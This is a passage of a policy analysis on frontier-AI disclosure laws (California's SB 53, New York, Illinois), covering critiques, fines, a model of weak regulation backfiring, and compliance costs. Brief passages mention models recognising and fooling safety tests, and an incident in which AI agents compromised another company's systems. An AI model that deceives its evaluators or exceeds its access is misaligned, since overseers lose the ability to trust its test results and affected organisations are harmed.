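Several organizations that usually resist technology regulation will accept disclosure rules on some conditions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Reason Foundation likes SB 53 for requiring reports instead of setting technical standards or making companies seek approval before a release. In return, it wants California to keep its definition of a frontier model current, states to align their definitions, and the emergency office to use the reports to help regulators understand the risks better.

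Others care more about who makes the rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy* objects to California and New York setting national standards, but concedes that both states' final laws were more moderate than earlier versions. It suggests that Congress let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation establish similar guidelines, which would keep much of the disclosure and remove the differences between states.

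In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models. A hospital or a bank can use a well-tested model carelessly, and the developer's safety framework won't prevent that. Rules for those industries could exist alongside SB 53, though they would add compliance costs.

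## The case that they are too weak

A Pareto improvement has to make someone better off, so a policy that costs nothing and achieves nothing doesn't qualify. Critics who put safety first suspect that the disclosure laws achieve close to nothing. They mostly accept that SB 53 is cheap, but think that's because it requires so little.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". The group also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

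### A known danger and no duty to act

The group's most serious objection is that a developer can find a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no legal duty to reduce it. Suppose a company learns in March that a model it released in January can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. It published a transparency report at release and doesn't have to publish another until it releases a new or substantially modified model. The discovery isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The company could apparently keep selling the model without telling anyone, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework or staying silent made an earlier statement misleading.

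Most frameworks would probably promise something. But a company can rewrite its framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that companies could do so even at the expense of public safety.

The group also expects the state to catch only fairly egregious violations, because SB 53 requires no audits. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, the vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety plans, while SB 53 gives state officials no authority to review what companies redact.

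Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to include outside verification and an agency that can set minimum standards and change which developers and incidents the law covers. It also wants federal experts to have legal powers to respond quickly if a catastrophe looks imminent. The group described New York's RAISE bill as a better model, because the version the legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York's final law instead mostly repeats California's text.

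These additions would make the law stronger but much harder to call nearly free, because nobody can estimate the cost of a safety standard that an agency hasn't written yet.

### A fine worth 13 minutes of revenue

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* suggests that SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million may be trivial for the companies the law covers. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The maximum fine is 0.01 percent of that, or about 13 minutes of revenue. The $10 million maximum that legislators removed would have been a little over two hours of revenue.

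The comparison shows that OpenAI could easily pay the fine, but not that the fine has no effect. A company deciding whether to break a rule should compare the fine with what it gains from that violation, not with its total revenue. If there is a 50 percent chance that the state will impose the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000. That is enough to stop a company from skipping an outside evaluation to save $200,000. But if skipping the evaluation lets the company launch before a rival and earn an extra $50 million, the fine is far too small. Restoring the $10 million maximum wouldn't deter that violation either, since at the same odds the fine would have to exceed $100 million.

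So the fine may get companies to file their documents on time but be too small to affect what they decide when racing competitors. The European Union's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, comes closer to the sums at stake. For a company that took in $10 billion every quarter, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

A lawsuit can also cost a company more than the fine. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a lawsuit by California's attorney general reduced that valuation by 0.01 percent, the company's owners would lose $125 million. OpenAI also remains far from profitable (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it has reason to care what investors think. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told the San Francisco Public Press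 that even a low fine sends a message, because without a penalty "there's absolutely no reason to comply".

The same article misreads the penalty as a charge for deaths when it divides the maximum fine by the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk to get $20,000 per life. The clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, punishes only breaches of the Act's own duties. A developer that followed its framework and reported the disaster on time would owe nothing under SB 53, however many people had died. Victims couldn't sue under the Act either, and would have to rely on other laws. These limits support the critics' case better than the $20,000 figure does.

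### How a weak standard can make AI less safe

A binding safety standard can also fail if lawmakers set it too low or impose it on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model of two companies that build a product in sequence:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies and penalizes any company that falls short.
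2. The developer of a general-purpose AI system decides how much to invest in its safety and its performance.
3. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, sees the result and decides how much further to improve it.
4. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the finished product. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.

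Laufer and colleagues also analyze a simpler version with safety alone. The figures below come from applying their formulas for that version to an example with safety measured in points and money in dollars. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the companies split evenly. Adding *x* points of safety costs a company (*x*²/100) million dollars, so ten points cost $1 million and 50 points cost $25 million.

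With no rule, the developer adds 25 points. It stops there because another point would cost it more than its $500,000 share of the added revenue. The specialist also stops at 25 points, for the same reason. The product reaches 50 points and brings in $50 million, and each company keeps $18.75 million after its costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 38 points, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist, because it knows the specialist must reach 38 points regardless. The specialist spends $14.44 million to do so and still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. The developer earns $19 million without spending anything, which is slightly more than before. The rule has cut the product's safety from 50 points to 38.

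| Rule | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 points | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Specialist must reach 38 | 38 points | $19 million | $4.56 million |
| Developer must reach 50 | 75 points | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| Developer must reach 50 and specialist 100 | 100 points | $25 million | $25 million |

In this example, a rule for the specialist backfires if it requires more than 37.5 points but fewer than 50. A lower requirement changes nothing, because the developer would earn less by relying on it than by investing as usual. A requirement of 60 would raise safety to 60, but the developer would contribute so little that the specialist would make no profit.

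The last row of the table is a Pareto improvement for the two companies, since both earn more and the product is twice as safe. An unenforced agreement wouldn't get them there. If the developer built to 50 points because the specialist promised to reach 100, the specialist would earn more by breaking the promise and stopping at 75, which would leave the developer with $12.5 million. The companies need an enforced rule, and they might want the government to impose one.

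Both results hold beyond this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs have this general form and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak standard for the specialist will backfire. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies negotiate how to split the revenue, and still found standards that backfired.

### How far the model applies to SB 53

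California's SB 53 regulates the developer, and in the paper's model, regulation doesn't backfire when only the developer is regulated. So the paper doesn't show that SB 53 makes AI less safe.

The law, though, lets the developer write its own minimum level of safety instead of setting one. In the example, the developer would write down 25 points or fewer, which is what it would have done anyway. If SB 53 did nothing else, the critics would be right that it has no effect. But both companies in the model can already see how safe the product is, so the model can't measure the benefit of disclosure, which is the law's main purpose. The model also assumes that customers pay for all extra safety. They may well pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for one that is less useful to terrorists, because most of the potential victims are strangers.

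The backfiring result is more relevant to proposals to regulate the uses of AI instead of frontier models. A weak rule for hospitals and banks that use AI could encourage the developer to leave safety work to them.

The third row of the table is a problem for people who want to strengthen SB 53 by adding a minimum standard for developers. Safety rises by half, but the developer loses a third of its profit while the specialist gains. Such a standard could easily be worth having, since the public would be safer, but it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement unless someone compensated the developer or the law also bound the specialist.

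### Critics who want binding limits

Some critics would accept those losses and much larger ones. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. It argues that mandatory safety frameworks are only a minor win because most leading companies already publish them, the existing ones wouldn't prevent human extinction, and companies will drop them when they become inconvenient.

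The essay argues that mandatory testing probably wouldn't do much better. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and an AI capable of killing everyone could presumably also fool its tests. If that's right, a company could honestly report good results shortly before a disaster. Testing could prevent the disaster only if it revealed the danger in time and the law then made the company stop.

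The essay also argues that passing a weak law takes time away from work on stronger ones. Advocates who spend a year on a transparency bill could have spent it campaigning for binding limits. If powerful AI arrives soon, there may not be time to do both.

The Future of Life Institute also wants limits on what companies build. In autumn 2026 it called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they manage the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, so a developer could describe a plan to automate all its research and then carry it out.

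These critics make a Kaldor-Hicks argument rather than seeking Pareto improvements. The essay grants that slower AI progress would delay real benefits, even under weak rules, but argues that reducing the risk of extinction easily justifies the delay. The argument therefore depends on how likely extinction is.

### False assurance

A weak law could do harm if people think it solves the problem. Stanford Law School argues that a disclosure law like SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the Chernobyl accident but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". It points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements haven't stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity.

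Those examples show that lawmakers can require disclosure for decades without solving the underlying problem. They don't show that disclosure had no effect, since obesity could have been worse without the labels. Stanford Law School says disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards. The school's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 as "vague" on safety, accountability and governance.

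The law could create false assurance. Legislators might move on to other subjects, voters might stop asking for more, and a company could answer questions about a dangerous model by saying that it complies with the law. Employees could suffer most directly. The San Francisco Public Press says the law's wording gives a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protection, so an engineer who believed the headlines and reported a danger could discover too late that the law protects only a narrow class of staff.

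Newsom's statements show how this might happen. When he signed SB 53, he wrote that California was "protecting our residents today". That is a much stronger claim than his admission of "a little, not enough", and more people probably saw it.

How much a law's weakness matters depends on what would happen without that law. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, a weak law would reduce it to 0.95 percent, and a strong law would reduce it to 0.5 percent. If the strong law has a 30 percent chance of passing when there is no weak law, the expected risk is 0.85 percent. If the weak law makes legislators complacent and cuts the strong law's chances to 15 percent, the expected risk rises to about 0.88 percent. If the strong law's chances stay at 30 percent, the expected risk falls to about 0.82 percent. In this example, the weak law raises the expected risk if it cuts the strong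 law's chances below about 22 percent.

The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls the complacency effect "regulation fatigue", but finds no clear evidence on whether weak rules make stronger ones more or less likely. Disclosure could also reduce complacency, because a thin framework or an alarming incident report would reassure few readers. But that requires someone to read the disclosures and the law to cover the incident, and it didn't cover several serious incidents in 2026.

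### The value of knowing before anyone sets a limit

Supporters reply that lawmakers need information before they can set sensible limits. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that the law is "evidence-generating policy". In Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), groups that have worked on the harms of social media wrote that policymakers failed to see those harms coming 15 years ago and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI.

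The case for information doesn't depend on trusting the companies. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* says published test results and whistleblower protections would make frightening AI behavior more likely to become known, including perhaps a "warning shot", an event scary enough to make governments pause AI development while they still can. A ban would also need some way to monitor developers, and later rules could require a shutdown based on the results of dangerous-capability tests.

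But according to the essay, incident reporting relies too much on luck. There may be no incident before the catastrophe, or there may be one that nobody notices or that comes too late for anyone to act.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how AI dangers will develop. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*, a defense of California's earlier, stronger bill, said the bill would make the most difference if dangers grew gradually enough for governments to respond. He conceded that to people who expect a sudden takeover by AI, it might look like "tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". SB 53 would offer even less protection in that case. If dangers grow gradually, though, regulators could learn from a few years of incident reports which ones are growing and what kind of limit might work.

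### Backing a weak law while asking for a strong one

Aaronson also argued that people who are serious about a problem shouldn't reject a useful step because they prefer a solution that nobody is offering. Several advocates of strong limits have accepted such steps. Michael Kleinman, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, praised SB 53 as "vital legislation" (Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*), and the institute later demanded limits on self-improving AI. The essay that favors a ban on superintelligence also supports weak rules. It notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't competing with any stronger bills, so an advocacy group gave up very little by endorsing them.

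The lead legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws haven't treated them as sufficient either. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, these legislators asked AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says outside parties would verify the agreement, which would be in addition to government action.

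A weak law can block stronger ones if it includes a clause overriding them, as SB 53 already does for laws passed by California's cities and counties. If Congress copied SB 53 and also overrode state laws on the subject, Illinois could lose its audits, and California could no longer fix the weaknesses in its own law. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when there is general agreement that it needs to change.

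## What compliance costs and whether it slows innovation

Some critics think the real costs of SB 53 are hidden, while others think the law costs developers little because it requires so little. Both claims are hard to check because California's legislative analysts estimated the law's cost to the state but not to the developers who must comply. The closest thing to an official estimate of a developer's paperwork burden comes from the abandoned federal reporting rule.

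### What the states spend

In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed the Appropriations Committee's cost estimates for the nearly final bill. The Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year to handle incident reports and risk summaries, and a significant one-time amount to set up the reporting system. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to review the law's definitions. If the Department of Justice hired staff to bring cases, it would need at least the low hundreds of thousands. The total is a few million dollars a year, excluding $2.5 million to plan the public computing cluster, a separate project in the same law.

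Some of these numbers come from the agencies that would receive the money, so they may be too high. In August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. At that point the bill still required audits and directed incident reports to the attorney general. Later amendments dropped the audits but sent the reports to the emergency office instead, so the state still has to pay someone to read them.

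At $4 million a year, SB 53 would cost each of California's roughly 39 million residents about ten cents. New York instead charges large developers for its office's running costs, and Illinois has similar fees, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. If New York's office also cost $4 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would owe $500,000, which could be more than some of them spend on writing the reports. Illinois legislators seem to have voted without a formal estimate of the public cost, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a record of the bill's progress up to May 30, lists no fiscal note.

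### Hours of paperwork

The federal rule would have made companies report large training runs and computing clusters every quarter. In the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. With the five companies that Winter and Bullock expected, it is 1,000 hours each. If an employee costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, an hour costs $250, and reporting would cost each company between $83,000 and $250,000 a year.

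The bureau gave the total without a breakdown, and an agency that wants to pass a rule has a reason to estimate low. The bureau did have some experience, though, because it had sent AI developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, replied that 333 hours "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved", but it didn't offer its own figure. CCIA (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Its members would have done the work, so they knew more about it than the bureau did, but they also stood to gain from making it sound burdensome. If the work took ten times as long as the bureau estimated, each of 15 companies would have spent about $830,000 a year, or 0.002 percent of $40 billion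 in revenue.

The proposed rule would also have required more than the one email every few months that Winter and Bullock describe. After the email, the bureau would have sent questions about how the company protected its training runs and model weights, who owned the weights, and what red-teaming had found. The company would have had 30 days to answer them all, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear.

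The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, raised another objection in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). It warned that reporting could burden open-source projects disproportionately, which often have no single owner to file. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because volunteer projects fall below its $500 million revenue threshold.

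The state laws require more writing than the federal rule did, because large developers must also publish a framework and a report on each new model. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises companies to set up risk assessments and to monitor for weight theft and loss of control. Staff must also learn to tell an ordinary bug from a critical safety incident quickly enough to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. These tasks follow from the statutes, though law firms sell this kind of help and have no reason to keep the list short.

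Mistakes can add to the cost of compliance. New York can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, so a month's delay could cost $30,000. In California, three business groups complained that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any fine, but they didn't get it. The attorney general is unlikely to seek the maximum for a typo, because the fine depends on how severe the violation is, but companies will still pay lawyers to guard against a fine.

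### Why the full duties start at $500 million

As an illustration, a developer might hire ten people to write its framework and reports, run the internal channel for whistleblowers and deal with state officials. At $500,000 each in salary, benefits and overheads, they would cost $5 million a year. The work is much the same for a company with one leading model whether it has a few hundred staff or tens of thousands.

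| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 percent |
| $100 million | 5 percent |
| $500 million | 1 percent |
| $40 billion | About 0.01 percent |

The company in the last row is roughly OpenAI's size, judging by OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. For a company that size, the cost is too small to influence any decision about research. A startup with $20 million in revenue would have to spend a quarter of it on compliance. The table also helps explain why California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The change cut the burden on the smallest company subject to the full duties from 5 percent of revenue to 1 percent.

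Ten people is a guess, and probably overstates how many the law adds, because a developer that already publishes a framework and system cards employs most of them. If eight of the ten would do the same work without SB 53, the law costs the company $1 million a year.

The revenue threshold also has a drawback, because revenue is a poor guide to whether a company's model is dangerous, even though it is a good guide to whether the company can afford lawyers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed to DeepSeek, a small company with a powerful model, and quoted the governor's experts, who had written that thresholds based on a developer's size "seem to be generally undesirable". The trade groups' larger members would also benefit if their smaller rivals had the same duties. Still, the groups are right that the threshold keeps the burden low by giving up information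 about some capable models.

A threshold based on spending might have been a better compromise. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably spent at least tens of millions of dollars on computing, and can afford a modest report even with no revenue.

### Testing a model

A safety framework means little unless someone tests the models. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release costs around $235,000. That is 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson called her figure "back-of-the-napkin math". She worked for the Center for AI Policy and was arguing that Congress could make testing compulsory, so a low figure helped her case.

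Estimates of training costs also vary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a figure of $41 million for GPT-4 from the research group Epoch AI, which would nearly double testing's share of the training cost, to 0.6 percent. But neither error matters much now. The same paper quotes Dario Amodei's prediction that a frontier model trained in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion. Even if good tests cost ten times as much as Wilson thought, they would come to about 0.2 percent of that.

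The estimates for Europe look much worse, but they appear to describe systems far cheaper to develop than a frontier model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the AI Act, reports that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. If both figures described the same project, it would have cost about €2.4 million to develop, which could be a hiring tool or a medical product. Applying the 17 percent to a $1 billion training run would give a compliance bill of $170 million, hundreds of times the €400,000 that the paper presents as the same burden.

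The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) more sensibly compares compliance costs with the total investment in each general-purpose model. But it estimated the cost of complying with an early draft of the Act, a year and a half before the Code of Practice existed. The Code calls for outside evaluation and detailed risk analysis that California's SB 53 does not, so its signatories surely pay more than they would under SB 53 alone, though how much more is still a guess.

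### Hiring an auditor

Illinois's audits will probably be the most expensive paperwork requirement in the three state laws, but companies haven't had to buy one yet. The price will depend on how thorough the audit is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers and governance experts, defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that could catch a company trying to deceive the auditor. Illinois requires something narrower than most of this, since its auditor only has to check whether a company follows its own framework.

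Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, also runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI wants to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff, or about $930,000 each. At that rate, six auditors working for three months would cost $1.4 million. This is only a rough guide, because the $13 million may have to last more than a year and a commercial auditor would add a profit. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, $1.4 million is again trivial. For one with $500 million, it is almost 0.3 percent of revenue, on top of the cost of staff to answer the auditor's questions.

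A shortage of auditors could push up the price of audits. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. Legislators put off the audits until 2028, which gives the auditing market some time to grow.

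Here are the main estimates side by side:

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it | Which way it may lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| State oversight under SB 53 | Low millions of dollars a year | Legislative analysts, partly from agency figures | High, because agencies want the funding |
| Federal reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year for all companies | The agency proposing the rule | Low, because it wanted the rule |
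| The same rule | Far more hours, with no figure | A trade group | High, because its members would do the work |
| Tests before release | $235,000 per model | An advocate of compulsory testing | Low |
| EU AI Act as a whole | Up to €400,000 or 17 percent | Earlier studies of the Act | Too high as a share for a frontier model |
| One Illinois audit | $1.4 million | Illustration based on an audit institute's budget | Unknown |

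Even the higher estimates of compliance costs are small for the companies that have the full duties, so any large loss a frontier developer suffers because of SB 53 will come from something other than compliance costs.

### Keeping a promise can cost more than writing it down

The bigger cost is likely to come from delay. OpenAI took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise its revenue by 10 percent, each day of delay costs it about $11 million in sales. The EU's Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model. If the company spent those four weeks only waiting, it would lose about $300 million in sales, more than a thousand times Wilson's price for the tests.

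That is close to a worst case. Evaluators can work while engineers finish the product and the sales team prepares the launch, so the evaluation may not delay the release at all. A company also loses less from a delay if its rivals have to wait too.

Paperwork costs a company about the same whether its model is safe or dangerous. A promise to hold back a dangerous model costs nothing until the company has one, and then it might cost billions. People who call SB 53 nearly free are thinking of the paperwork, while people who fear for innovation are often thinking of the cost of holding back a model. A framework reduces risk only if it delays or changes a release, so the safety benefit comes from the promise that could prove expensive.

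SB 53 causes only part of that second cost. When OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's own safety standards, it presumably lost a good deal of revenue, but it might have shelved the model even without SB 53. The law causes a delay only if the company would otherwise have broken its promise. And since a company can rewrite its framework, the most it can lose this way because of SB 53 is roughly what it would lose by publicly explaining why it was dropping the commitment.

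### Studies of other regulations

Economists have better data on older rules. The best-known study of rules that apply above a certain company size is *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen. In France, a company that hires its 50th employee takes on many extra duties under labor law. The economists combined administrative records on French companies with their patents, and found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies just below the threshold also responded less to a rise in demand for their products, as though they were avoiding growth. The economists fitted a model of the economy to these data and estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation in France by about 5 percent. The rules discouraged small improvements more than radical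 inventions.

The threshold effect could carry over to SB 53 for a company close to the $500 million revenue threshold. If the developer with $500 million in revenue and $5 million in compliance costs keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, compliance costs it 5 percent of its profit, twice the French figure. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue and the same margin, the same $5 million is 0.06 percent of profit. France's overall 5 percent loss doesn't carry over, because France has thousands of companies with about 50 employees, while SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight developers, most of them far above $500 million in revenue.

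Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, suggests that rules that apply to everyone can slow innovation, even when many people defend them as good for trust in technology. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

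But the GDPR changed what apps could do with people's data, which was the source of income for many of them, and it applied to a student with one app as well as to Google. SB 53 doesn't change what a product can do, and it exempts the student. The study is more relevant to what might happen if legislators extended detailed safety duties to every company that builds on a frontier model than to SB 53.

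Investors reacted to the GDPR too. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the European Union and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the US, weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent and the average amount raised per deal by about 40 percent. The comparison is sound if nothing else caused European and American investment to diverge in those months. It measures only the short run, when investors were still unsure how strictly regulators would enforce the law. New York's law creates some similar uncertainty because its new office can write further rules. But it exempts the startups that venture capitalists usually fund from most of its duties, so any effect on them would have to come from fear of later laws or from customers who demand the same documents.

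An event study, which checks whether a company's shares moved unusually on the day a bill passed or failed, would reveal almost nothing about the effect of SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Newsom signed it, and Google, Microsoft and Meta earned most of their money from other products. A cost of $5 million a year forever is worth about $100 million today at a 5 percent interest rate. That is 0.003 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company, whose shares can easily move 300 times as much on an ordinary day. Investors' fear of much harsher laws to come could move share prices noticeably, but an event study couldn't separate that fear from the day's other news.

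### Signs since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is no sign of a slowdown so far. Anthropic announced its powerful Mythos model about three months after the law took effect. By autumn, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

This rules out a disaster but not a moderate loss. If SB 53 had made OpenAI 1 percent less valuable, its owners would have lost $12.5 billion, and nobody could detect that loss during an investment boom. Comparing California with other states wouldn't help much either, because the law applies to a developer's work as a whole and the leading companies all sell their products in California.

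The companies' own behavior is more informative. OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2026, with SB 53 in force, it supported the Illinois bill, which has most of the same duties and adds an annual audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI as calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". Anthropic also supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House 110 to 0.

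OpenAI probably wouldn't have endorsed a stricter version of California's rules if it had found them crippling, but its support doesn't prove that they cost nothing. It had already paid to comply with California's SB 53, so a third state's law with nearly the same text added little cost apart from the audit. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, and a large developer may prefer that to waiting for a state to pass different rules. It may also expect the audit to be harder on smaller rivals. TechNet, which represents a wider range of companies, still objected to the audits.

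### What would settle the question

The first actual cost figures will probably come from New York. Once its office starts charging developers in 2027, its budget will show what oversight costs and how much of that each company pays. From 2028, auditors' fees in Illinois could show what audits cost, if the companies or the state disclose them.

In principle, a state could easily measure the cost of paperwork inside a company by asking each large developer how many hours its staff spent on the framework, the reports and the incident system, and how many hours they spent on similar work in 2025. The 2025 figure matters more, because without it a company can count its whole safety team as a cost of the law. California's Department of Technology, which has to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, could use the answers to judge whether $500 million is the right threshold.

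Measuring delay takes more cooperation from developers, who hold the necessary information and may regard it as a trade secret. Researchers would need to know when each model was ready for release apart from its safety checks, when it came out, and why there was a gap. They would also need to know whether the company's framework had required the wait before SB 53 made the framework binding. A confidential survey covering the two years before and after January 2026 could collect this information from five to eight companies in a few weeks, but with so few companies, one postponed model could change the average a great deal.

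## Whether disclosure laws change what developers do and governments learn

SB 53 probably costs a large developer only a few million dollars a year, so even a small improvement that wouldn't have happened otherwise would make it worth having. The law's effect is hard to see, though, because the leading companies published frameworks and announced some of their accidents before California required it.

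### What the frameworks promise

Just before SB 53 took effect, most safety frameworks promised little that an outsider could check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it ignores and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

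| Company | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
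| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had on each criterion. A typical company could therefore triple its score using only existing provisions.

Some of the gaps are basic. Nine of the 12 frameworks had no process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. All scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk the company would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

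The benchmark is deliberately harsh, since it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third with 24 percent. However, they published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for favoritism.

A bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues rated documents, not conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company with careful engineers and a terse framework would score badly. Ratings that include other evidence can produce a different order. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the site AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

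The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of these broader ratings. It grades companies on dozens of indicators, including their safety research. In December 2025 its top grade, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, was a C+, up from a C a year earlier. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added new companies and harder questions, so not all of the drop means that companies became more secretive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares frameworks without scoring them and finds that many share parts such as capability thresholds and protection for model weights.

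All these editions were published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they show what companies did when publishing was voluntary or the law was still on its way. The voluntary system had some effect, since the 12 companies wrote their frameworks after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But six others that made the same promise, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

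### Whether binding promises became vaguer

People who wanted a stronger law and people who wanted none both predicted that fines for broken promises would encourage developers to make vague ones. Several promises did become weaker, but it isn't clear from the timing that SB 53 was the cause.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
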